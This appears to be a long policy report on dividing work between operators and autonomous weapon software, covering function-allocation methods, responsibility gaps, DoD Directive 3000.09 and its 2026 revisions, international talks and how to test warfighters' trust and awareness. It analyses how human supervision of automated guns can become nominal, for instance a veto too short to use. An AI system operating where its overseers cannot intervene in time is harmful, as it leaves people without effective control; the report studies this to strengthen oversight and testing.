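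The "monitor" row in the table shows a different fault. Nobody assigned the operator to watch the software, but an operator who will be blamed for its shots will watch it anyway, and no specification includes the time that takes.

Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* describes a Georgia Tech project for NASA that counted this hidden work in airliner cockpits. The researchers simulated an airliner's arrival and approach under four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual. For each, they marked the functions where responsibility and authority did not match, and counted the resulting monitoring separately from all other monitoring. The pilots were computer models, so the counts can show how much monitoring each division of work requires, but not how well a real pilot would do it.

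### Fixed lists, shared initiative and joint work

The oldest method of dividing tasks gives each one to the person or machine that does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up 11 statements comparing people with machines. They rated people better at improvising and exercising judgement, for example, and machines better at responding quickly and doing repetitive work.

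Researchers have criticised the list ever since and still cite it. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* attributes its survival to meeting six criteria for a good scientific theory, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. The list is also a reasonable starting point for dividing tasks at the base, where software should probably search the sky and a person should probably judge the unusual cases.

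Bainbridge objected that the list does not cover how to integrate the person and the computer, or how to maintain the person's skill and motivation. For example, an operator who never searches the sky may gradually become less able to recognize an odd radar return, and will then judge the unusual cases worse.

A fixed division of tasks also can't adapt when the situation changes. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) contrasts static allocation, which designers set in advance, with dynamic allocation, which shifts tasks according to the situation and especially the operator's mental load. Dynamic allocation leaves open whether the person or the machine has authority and responsibility. If the base's software takes over identification when five drones appear, its authority grows just when the operator is least able to check it. If the operator has to order the handover, they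 have one more task when they are busiest. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe a scheme for naval drone boats that lets crews configure which actions need approval, and list confusion about who is in control among its disadvantages.

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can start a change in who does what. The operator might hand three drones to the software, or the software might flag a doubtful one for the operator to check. Johnson and colleagues, in their critique of autonomy levels, credit this approach with letting people and machines work in parallel, but complain that in practice its designers still concentrate on who gets each task and who has the authority to act.

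They prefer to begin with what each party needs from the other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, set out a method for this, built on three requirements:

- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each party acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
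- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions. The operator at the base needs to know the reason for a label, which object the gun will fire at next, and when. The operator also needs to be able to correct the label. The software needs the list of friendly flights, an estimate of how long the operator takes to respond, and a way to draw the operator's attention to the one object out of five whose label is uncertain.

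To find these needs, designers fill in a colour-coded table. For each task, they rate one party's capacity to do it as green (can do it), yellow (not fully reliable), orange (some capacity but not enough) or red (none). They also rate how well the other party could help, then swap the roles and repeat. The software at the base would probably get yellow for telling drones from helicopters. The operator would get yellow as a helper, meaning that a person could make the result more reliable. The designer would then know to build a way for doubtful cases to reach the operator in time. Using the Fitts list, the designer would have assigned identification to the better performer without planning for the other party's help.

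Getting help with a task creates new needs. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog, who no longer depends on sight to get around but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. The base's labelling software creates a similar need, because someone has to tell it about tonight's helicopters. Johnson and colleagues also warn against showing everyone everything, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

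### Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared these approaches in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*. They imagined a mission against an enemy's air defences in which an F-35 fighter works with "loyal wingmen", drones that fly ahead of the piloted aircraft. The drones get closer to the missile launchers than the pilot does and send back up-to-date information.

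They varied complexity (the number of radars, launchers and command posts in the enemy's defences) and dynamism (how much the threat from incoming enemy fighters changed). They kept the friendly aircraft and the number of targets to strike the same.

In the approach called levels of automation, planners decide before take-off what the drone does and what the pilot does. This works if the defences are where the planners expected. If enemy fighters appear, the pilot may have to leave, and the planners must have decided in advance who then takes over the search. Mixed initiative would allow the drone to offer to continue alone, or the pilot to tell it to. Coactive design would also have let the pilot see what the drone had found and its next planned action, so the two would already share this information if their roles suddenly changed.

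The researchers rated each approach after workshops with military officers:

| Conditions | Levels of automation | Mixed initiative | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | High coordination, medium cost | Very high coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, high cost |
| High complexity | High coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |
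| High dynamism | Medium coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |

Stensrud and colleagues conclude that planned levels suit simple, stable missions, and that mixed initiative and coactive design become preferable as missions become more complex and dynamic. Their ratings only partly support this. Coactive design is never rated above "medium" for coordination, and mixed initiative is rated higher in every row of the table. The advantage of coactive design in the harder conditions is its lower cost. Planned levels also keep a "high" rating for coordination in complex conditions, although the theoretical part of the paper predicts that they will work poorly there.

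No pilot flew anything in this study, and the researchers call the ratings preliminary. The more useful findings are probably about where the approaches add work. Planning who does what took a fair amount of effort even for the simple mission. Under mixed initiative, the exchanges between pilot and drone could overload the pilot, who in a fast fight would have to set priorities and leave the details to the drone. The researchers suggest combining the approaches, for example by using "playbooks" of prepared manoeuvres to keep a flexible team predictable.

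A team of people and machines can coordinate well and still break the law. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argues that researchers should identify which ways of dividing work between people and autonomous weapons can uphold the laws of war, and that designers must account for the known problems of human-automation teams.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the base's software labels a friendly helicopter hostile, the countdown runs out and the gun shoots it down. The commander chose veto mode on a night with friendly flights. The operator didn't cancel the shot. The developer trained the model on too few pictures of helicopters in the dark, and the tester passed the system after trials with only one object in the sky at a time. Each of the four is partly responsible and can blame the other three.

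Some philosophers think cases like this leave a responsibility gap. People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it. The developer could not have predicted this error, because nobody wrote the rule that led the model to misidentify the helicopter. The commander knew less about the model than the developer did, and the operator had ten seconds to do a task that takes twenty. The software made the mistake, but punishing it would be pointless. If this argument is right, armed forces that delegate more to learning systems will cause more deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

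Someone may still be blamed, most likely the operator, even though no operator could have controlled what happened. The firing log will show that the "cancel" button worked and that nobody pressed it. A finding of operator error also spares the contractor a redesign and the commander questions about veto mode.

The usual reply is that armed forces have always delegated the use of lethal force. A commander who orders an artillery barrage doesn't control where each shell lands, and one who sends out a patrol can't foresee everything its members will do, but each is still responsible for whether the order was reasonable, given what they knew and should have found out. By the same reasoning, the base's commander is responsible for using veto mode with helicopters nearby, even if nobody could have predicted the software's exact mistake.

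In its narrower legal sense, "command responsibility" means that commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits a gun's software badly because software can't commit a crime. The reply is stronger when it relies on the commander's own decision to use the weapon.

In that form the reply seems mostly right, and there will nearly always be a person whose decision deserves scrutiny. But it depends on the commander being able to find out what the weapon would do. Suppose the tester had reported 95% accuracy on stored images, and nobody had measured how often operators catch a wrong label in ten seconds. The commander would then have chosen veto mode based on a guess about the operator, and part of the responsibility would belong to whoever tested the gun without an operator.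 The reply also protects the operator only if the commander's responsibility replaces the operator's instead of adding to it.

*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* proposes that these teams must be designed so that an inquiry can trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. It would arrange people and machines in a hierarchy in which each reports to one superior and has a fixed authorised power. Before acting, a machine predicts the consequences. If the effect is in doubt, or the action would exceed the machine's limits, it refers the decision to its superior with its reasons.

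At the base, the gun might have authority to fire at small, fast objects, while the operator decides on anything the size of a helicopter. This would help, but the machine can refer only the cases it classifies as doubtful. If it classifies the helicopter as a small drone with 94% confidence, it will fire without consulting the operator, as it is authorised to do. The inquiry will find someone responsible, but that person may have had no chance to prevent the shot.

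Civilian law offers a clearer way to divide responsibility. The same paper describes a review of automated vehicles by the law commissions of England and Scotland, which considered levels of autonomy legally meaningless and treated a vehicle as either autonomous or not. If it is autonomous, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are liable. Otherwise, the driver is. A military version of this rule would force someone to declare, for each mode of the gun, whether the operator is answerable for its shots. Veto mode would be the hardest to classify, because the operator would appear to an investigator to be in control even when the drones are so fast that the gun is effectively autonomous.

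McDermott and colleagues argue that because people are ultimately accountable for how a system performs, they must be able to stop it, redirect it, change its level of autonomy or override it. The principle also applies in reverse, so an operator who had no workable way to stop a shot should not be held accountable for it.

### A proposal for human involvement at every level

In April 2026 two researchers published a proposal, *Losing the Loop*, through the National Defense University, the Pentagon's institution for higher military education. The views are their own, not the university's. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, and that more autonomy does not by itself raise it. They describe five levels of autonomy and the kind of engagement each one requires. The right-hand column below applies their levels to a wrong label at the base.

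| Level | The person's role | Engagement required | What the person can do about one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Decides directly | Interpret and validate the outputs | Reject it |
| 2. Advisory | Has primary authority but relies on the AI's options | Question the assumptions and the model's logic | Reject it, if the other options are still visible |
| 3. Supervisory | Oversees and can intervene | Fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews | Stop the shot, if a review comes early enough |
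| 4. Conditional | Authorises the design and the mission in advance | Ethical constraints and accountability within the system | Nothing at the time |
| 5. High autonomy | Has strategic oversight, away from the moment of action | Institutional control, validation before deployment, limits in doctrine | Nothing at the time |

Annett and Giordano propose combining human and machine command in a model called SYNTHComm (Synthesized Command and Control). It has checkpoints where a person must take part once a situation escalates past a set threshold. It also includes transparent AI outputs and decision logs that others can audit. Commanders adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and the risk.

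Annett and Giordano acknowledge that operators at the middle levels choose among options a machine has already selected, and that at the higher levels human judgement moves into design and policy. They reject passive monitoring as insufficient, but their definition of meaningful involvement is looser than that suggests. It requires a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge "and/or" override the system's outputs, either at the point of decision or through authority over the design. A general who approved the gun's settings last year could therefore meet the definition even if nobody at the base could stop a shot.

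Controlling a system's design can give a person real authority over it. A commander who keeps the gun switched off while helicopters are flying protects them better than an operator who has ten seconds to veto a shot. But the commander needs to know in advance how the gun will behave, and Annett and Giordano don't report testing whether commanders can know this, or testing any other part of their model.

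The three mechanisms help the person on duty to different degrees. Transparent outputs make it easier to see what the machine is doing, if there is time to read them. Logs help a later inquiry but can't stop a shot, and a log that records only that the operator didn't press the button makes it easier to blame the operator. Only the checkpoints could give the operator more than a formal role, but that depends on what the machine does if nobody responds, which the proposal doesn't specify. The operator has a real decision if the gun waits for a response, but if it goes ahead after ten seconds, the operator has only the same kind of veto that failed to save the helicopter.

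## What do military rules require of human judgement and of testing?

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although people often cite it as if it did, and it permits weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

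### How the directive sorts weapons

In the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon's category depends on who selects the targets:

- Autonomous: once someone has activated it, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- Operator-supervised autonomous: the weapon can do the same, but its design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
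- Semi-autonomous: an operator selects the targets, one by one or as a specific group, and the weapon engages only those.

A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a type of tank. A crew that fires at four tanks it has seen on a road is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the crew sends a drone to find and hit any tank of that type in a valley, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

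Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the crew can no longer choose one. They still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile could therefore fall into a different category if crews used it carelessly.

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

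Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, with some large exceptions. The table applies the rules to the invented base from the earlier sections and to the sonar aid.

| Weapon or software | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Base gun that fires only at drones the operator approves | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Base gun that fires at attacking drones unless the operator cancels | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because it defends a staffed base |
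| The same gun on a vehicle that hunts enemy trucks, with an operator able to cancel | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Gun that picks its own targets with no operator able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jammer that picks out and jams drones by itself | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor kinetic | No |
| Sonar aid that circles possible threats | Not a weapon system | The directive doesn't apply |

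The categories don't depend on how much the operator knows. An operator who has three seconds, a red box and an "approve" button still selects the target, so the gun is semi-autonomous and no senior official has to review it.

The directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, along with cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed vehicles (last row of the table). A program that gives planners a list of suggested targets could therefore fall outside it, even though one error in that program can affect far more strikes than a fault in one gun. The think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

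### What counts as appropriate judgement?

The glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The judgement must be over "the use of force", which could mean the decision to fire at one drone or the decision to leave the gun on all night. The weapon's design only has to allow that judgement. Other clauses require operators and commanders to use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war, and the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement.

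There is a decent case for leaving the phrase loose, because a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would stop a ship from defending itself against a salvo of missiles. But testers need a standard that a weapon can pass or fail, and they can't tell from the phrase whether ten seconds is enough time for human judgement, or whether one approval may cover five drones. Campaigners want "meaningful human control" instead, and a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026 described the American wording as far short of that.

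Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the American news site NOTUS, a Pentagon official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true in practice, but it doesn't match the text, which never uses the phrase "in the loop" and defines a class of weapons by their ability to continue without an operator.

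### The tests it requires

The testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Each weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational tests that give "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stop or prompt the operator for more input. Testers must analyse unexpected behaviour and, for weapons with AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

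The section on testing doesn't mention operators, but the rules on design do. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It seems hard to check this without having trained operators use the controls.

The directive's strongest requirement applies only to weapons that go through senior review. Before these weapons are fielded, officials must verify that their capabilities, controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a test with warfighters in the loop, but it sets no minimum number of operators, no limit on how long they may take and no maximum error rate. Before development, officials check only that the design includes the necessary capabilities.

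The rules for updates are even weaker on this point. When engineers change the software after the first operational test, testers must confirm that critical safety features haven't degraded, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. This is a sensible way to find software faults, but a retrained model could keep every safety feature and start making different mistakes. A crew that had learned the old model's mistakes would be watching for the wrong ones. The Pentagon's operational test director can order further tests when an update creates a new operating state, but a change in where the model makes mistakes may not count as one.

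### Senior review and its exceptions

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second time. The officials check, among other things, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, the test plans or results, and a legal review. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. If developers retrain a model every month, someone has to decide when the small changes add up to a substantial difference.

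None of this applies to the base's gun, because operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend staffed bases, vehicles or ships against drone, missile or similar attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. Navies have relied on automatic guns of this kind for decades, so the exemption isn't a new loophole for AI.

The exemption depends on real supervision, though, which by definition means that the operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. At the base, the operator needs twenty seconds to check an object and cancel, but has only ten. One could reasonably argue that this gun isn't operator-supervised and should go to senior review. To settle the argument, officials would need a trial with operators to establish the twenty-second figure. The directive provides for officials to document an exemption before development and again before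 fielding, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether the operator can intervene in time.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and bills, reproduces a provision on notifying Congress about such waivers.

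Outsiders can't judge how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. Designers may have kept their weapons within the exemptions, or the reviews may have been secret.

The 2023 revision of the directive changed little of substance. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense, and added ethical principles, a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs review, and a working group to help officials through the review process. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch agreed that little had changed but objected to this,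 calling the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guide to how American forces decide what to attack. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes a shift from today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. These changes would move humans from in the loop to on the loop, and possibly out of it.

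The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. The same document warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. In response to the report, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This statement is about current practice, so it can be true even though the doctrine describes plans for something different in the future.

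President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The methods may be classified, and the memorandum provides for publishing them only "where appropriate".

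The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator who switches off the base's gun after one bad shot would meet that definition, and arguably a commander who reads the log the next morning and changes the settings would too. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it also doesn't tell the Pentagon to remove the phrase from the directive.

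The deadline for the new directive was 3 September. Searches in early December 2026 found no public text of an update and no credible report that the Pentagon had issued one. The Pentagon's list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version on 13 August, but that was before the deadline. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Department of Defense's second name since September 2025.) An unpublished update may exist, since the April doctrine went unreported for about two months. For now, the 2023 text is the latest public version.

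Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

The June memorandum also limits what suppliers can demand. The Pentagon, which used Anthropic's AI tools in operations against Iran, fell out with the company because it insisted that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This leaves the rules on human judgement largely to the Pentagon, the president and Congress.

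On 30 September, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a team to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. One of the team's jobs, according to the National Law Review, is to try out a way of buying weapons that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. This would bring operators in early, as the specialists at the Seoul summit had wanted. It will produce better evidence only if someone measures how the operators perform, rather than just asking them what they would like changed.

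Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memorandum schedules the choice of a commander for 7 January. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law, and only its special budget and buying powers may need legislation.

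### Who does the testing

The armed service that develops a weapon normally also tests it, but the law puts a separate office above the services, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to report the faults of weapons they wanted to buy. The president nominates the director, subject to Senate confirmation, and the director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on its operational tests. The law also largely bars the weapon's contractors from running those tests.

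Under Directive 3000.09, this office oversees the standards for realistic operational testing. It approves test plans for the largest programmes and for others placed under its oversight, and evaluates whether their weapons have met the standards. Smaller programmes must still test their weapons, but their own service judges the results. Many drones are cheap and come from small programmes, so the independent office may review the fastest-changing weapons least.

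In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying that it did redundant work that the law didn't require. Former directors of the office objected. The administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The director's legal powers haven't changed, but using them takes people. Someone has to read a test plan closely enough to notice that the operators will face only one drone at a time, or that the contractor's engineers will be coaching them. A large office doesn't guarantee good tests, but unless this one had people to spare, halving its staff means it must cover fewer programmes or examine each less closely. The cut also came as AI was adding to the work, since each retrained model may need testing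 again.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to give the same office more to do. Its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law and charge the office with ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The bill would also require weapons to:

- let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an engagement
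- switch to manual control through a fail-safe
- give controllers adequate data for monitoring
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

It would also set up a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS observes that the text still doesn't define appropriate human judgement. The Arms Control Association sees the listed features as an attempt to do so. They make the phrase more concrete, but they are features of a machine. The base's gun would pass on that point because it has a working "cancel" button, even though its operator can't press it in time.

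The testing requirements in Directive 3000.09 are only departmental policy, so the waiver board that the Pentagon created in January 2026 can probably set them aside until Congress makes them law.

Section 917 of the same bill, by contrast, would authorise a robotic and autonomous systems command, similar to what Hegseth has proposed, with its own budget and operational test authority. The command would also be responsible for doctrine, joint training and operational use, so it would be testing weapons that it was under pressure to field.

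Each armed service already has its own operational test organisation, so this arrangement is less unusual than it sounds. The command would have plenty of operators at hand, which could make crew trials quicker and more frequent. The danger is that its testers would answer to a commander whose success depends on how many drones reach the force. To make the arrangement work, Congress would probably need to let the testers report bad results outside the command and keep an independent office with enough staff to check their work.

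None of this is law yet. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the final bill still had to be negotiated and that Democrats were due to take over both chambers of Congress. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported weaker prospects for the command.

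### The risk of waiting

The Pentagon answers demands for more testing by arguing that delay also leads to deaths. Hegseth applied this argument to defences against drones in a memorandum signed on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Legal reviews of these weapons should take ten days once the lawyers have the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The Pentagon later issued a "corrected copy", Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

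The argument is good but limited. If the base faces two drone raids a month and a proper crew trial would take three months, waiting for the results means facing six raids without the gun, and people may die in any of them. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar allowance. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, and adds that this doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

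The memorandum also has safeguards. It counts a purchase or a test as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely, with the right training. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. At the base, officials could have the gun installed at once, allow only approval mode while helicopters are flying, and run the crew trial in the meantime.

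A more worrying rule requires officials to use another service's test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. This makes sense for the gun's ability to hit a drone, since a drone of a given type flies much the same way everywhere, but less so for the operator's ability to cancel a bad shot, which depends on local air traffic, the number of screens and how tired the crew is. A second base could face the same drones as the first but have five times as many friendly helicopters. Someone would have to recognise the helicopters as a material change, which the memorandum only discourages.

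This memorandum covers only counter-drone systems, for which the threat is immediate and the target is usually a machine. The case for accepting delay is stronger for a weapon that attacks people or vehicles, especially if forces already have another way to do the job.

### International rules

Most countries have a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

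Article 36 doesn't mention tests with operators, but a review may still need them. If lawyers approve the base's gun because an operator can stop it from firing at a civilian aircraft, they need a trial to show that operators can do so in time.

The texts from the summits on responsible military AI are voluntary. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, the United States launched a political declaration that calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. It also calls for training that helps users avoid automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence. It doesn't call for typical users to take part in the tests. The blueprint agreed in Seoul in 2024 calls for appropriate human involvement, which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase.

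Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In early September 2026 they worked in Geneva on a draft that would have required a human to verify any AI-identified target before a strike. American and Russian delegates had that requirement removed, along with requirements that the systems work "predictably" and "reliably", according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, adds that the changes took about 15 hours on the last day. The account comes from three people familiar with the closed sessions.

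The American position on human verification matches Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require it either. The objection to "reliably" is harder to reconcile with the directive, because the Pentagon's own rules require reliability testing. Perhaps the delegates didn't want a standard that Washington can change by itself to become an obligation to other countries. The deleted words were also the parts of the draft that testers could most easily have turned into measurements.

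The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people.

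About 100 countries had supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The experts could still restore the human check on targets, but the convention works by consensus, so either of the countries that removed the check in September could block it again.

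## How is a test with warfighters designed and measured?

Testers have typical users carry out missions with the system, including some in which the machine is wrong or broken. They record what the users did, what they knew at the time and how the mission turned out. Directive 3000.09 doesn't explain how to run these tests, but much of the American advice is in the human systems integration framework, one of four that CDAO announced in May 2024.

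The framework lists 13 concepts for testers to consider. The table groups the main ones by what the user has to do. The questions are about the invented base from the earlier sections, in a version where software labels approaching objects and the gun fires only if the operator approves.

| The user must... | Concept | A question for the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and predict the system | Mental model (the user's idea of how it works) | Does the operator think the software knows about tonight's friendly flights? |
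| | Knowledge of its limits | Does the operator know that it's worse at night? |
| | Information quality | Is the camera picture sharp enough to check a label? |
| | Situational awareness | Can the operator say where the helicopters are? |
| | Explanations | Do the software's reasons help the operator spot a wrong label? |
| Decide when to use it | Trust | Does the operator check labels more carefully when they are less reliable? |
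| | Workload | Can the operator still check them when five objects arrive together? |
| | Unexpected behaviour | Does the operator notice if the labels stop updating? |
| Make it act as intended | Task division | Does everyone know who is watching for friendly aircraft? |
| | Usability | Can the operator correct a label quickly? |
| | Training | Is the standard course enough to reach this performance? |

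Factors in several of these rows can cause the same mistake. An operator who approves a shot at a friendly helicopter may have seen a blurred picture, had too many objects to check, or wrongly believed that the software would have recognised a friendly flight. Testers need measures that can tell these causes apart.

### Reliance and calibrated trust

The most direct way to measure trust is to watch what people do with the machine's advice. Testers log each label the machine gives an object, the operator's response and how long the response took. They then compare the responses with what the objects really were.

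The share of labels an operator accepts is, by itself, a weak measure of how well the operator judges them. Suppose the software labels 100 objects and gets 90 right. One operator accepts the 90 correct labels and rejects the 10 wrong ones. A second operator also accepts 90 labels but picks them at random, which on average means accepting 81 correct labels and 9 wrong ones. Both accept 90% of the advice from a system that is 90% accurate, so by this measure both have perfectly calibrated trust. But the first makes 100 correct decisions and the second makes 82, fewer than the 90 that would come from accepting every label.

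Testers therefore need to measure how often operators accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, both in conditions where the machine does well and in conditions where it does badly. If the machine's labels are 96% accurate by day and 80% accurate at night, and operators accept 95% of them at both times, the operators either don't know about the drop in accuracy or can't do anything about it.

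An operator who accepts a correct label from the software may have recognised the drone unaided, so agreement alone doesn't measure reliance. Testers can ask for the operator's own judgement before showing the label and count how often the operator switches. But asking first changes the job, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Comparing operators with and without the software avoids that problem but shows only the software's average effect.

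Counts of how often people overrule a machine are also hard to interpret, because an override can prevent a mistake or cause one. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), a non-military study, had human experts and AI agents manage a simulated crisis with spills that could harm civilians. Among other things, it counted how often the experts took over or reassigned a task against the AI's recommendation. Evaluators can tell whether those overrides helped only by checking the result of each one.

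### Awareness and prediction

To measure situational awareness, testers can freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the warfighters questions, such as where the friendly helicopters are, which object is the most dangerous and which will come into range next. They check the answers against the simulator's record.

These probes test memory, which isn't quite the same as awareness. An operator who can't recall a helicopter's altitude but can find it in one second may be well prepared. The pauses also interrupt the mission, and operators may start memorising what they expect to be asked next. Testers can't freeze the aircraft in a live exercise, so they have to ask short questions during the mission, which gives the operator more to do.

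It's much easier to ask people how aware they felt. The spill study did this with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire that three experts filled in after each run. In its simplest form the score is:

understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Suppose an operator rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4, for a score of 5. New software then makes the job feel easier, and the operator lowers the demand rating to 2. The score rises to 8, although the operator's understanding hasn't changed. The understanding rating is also only the operator's opinion. An operator who has missed a second helicopter doesn't know it, and can honestly report excellent awareness. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside the probes because they help show whether an operator who is wrong is also confident, which is more dangerous than being wrong and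 unsure.

Testers can examine an operator's mental model of the machine by asking the operator to predict its next action, such as how it will label an object or what it will do if the data link fails. DoD's manual on operational testing tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. Without those harder cases, an operator can score well without knowing the software's limits. If 90 of 100 objects are ordinary drones that the software correctly labels "hostile drone", an operator who always predicts that label scores at least 90%. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the operator could have acted on it in time.

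People may like the software's explanations even when the explanations don't help them, so testers should show them to some operators, hide them from others, and compare how many wrong labels each group catches.

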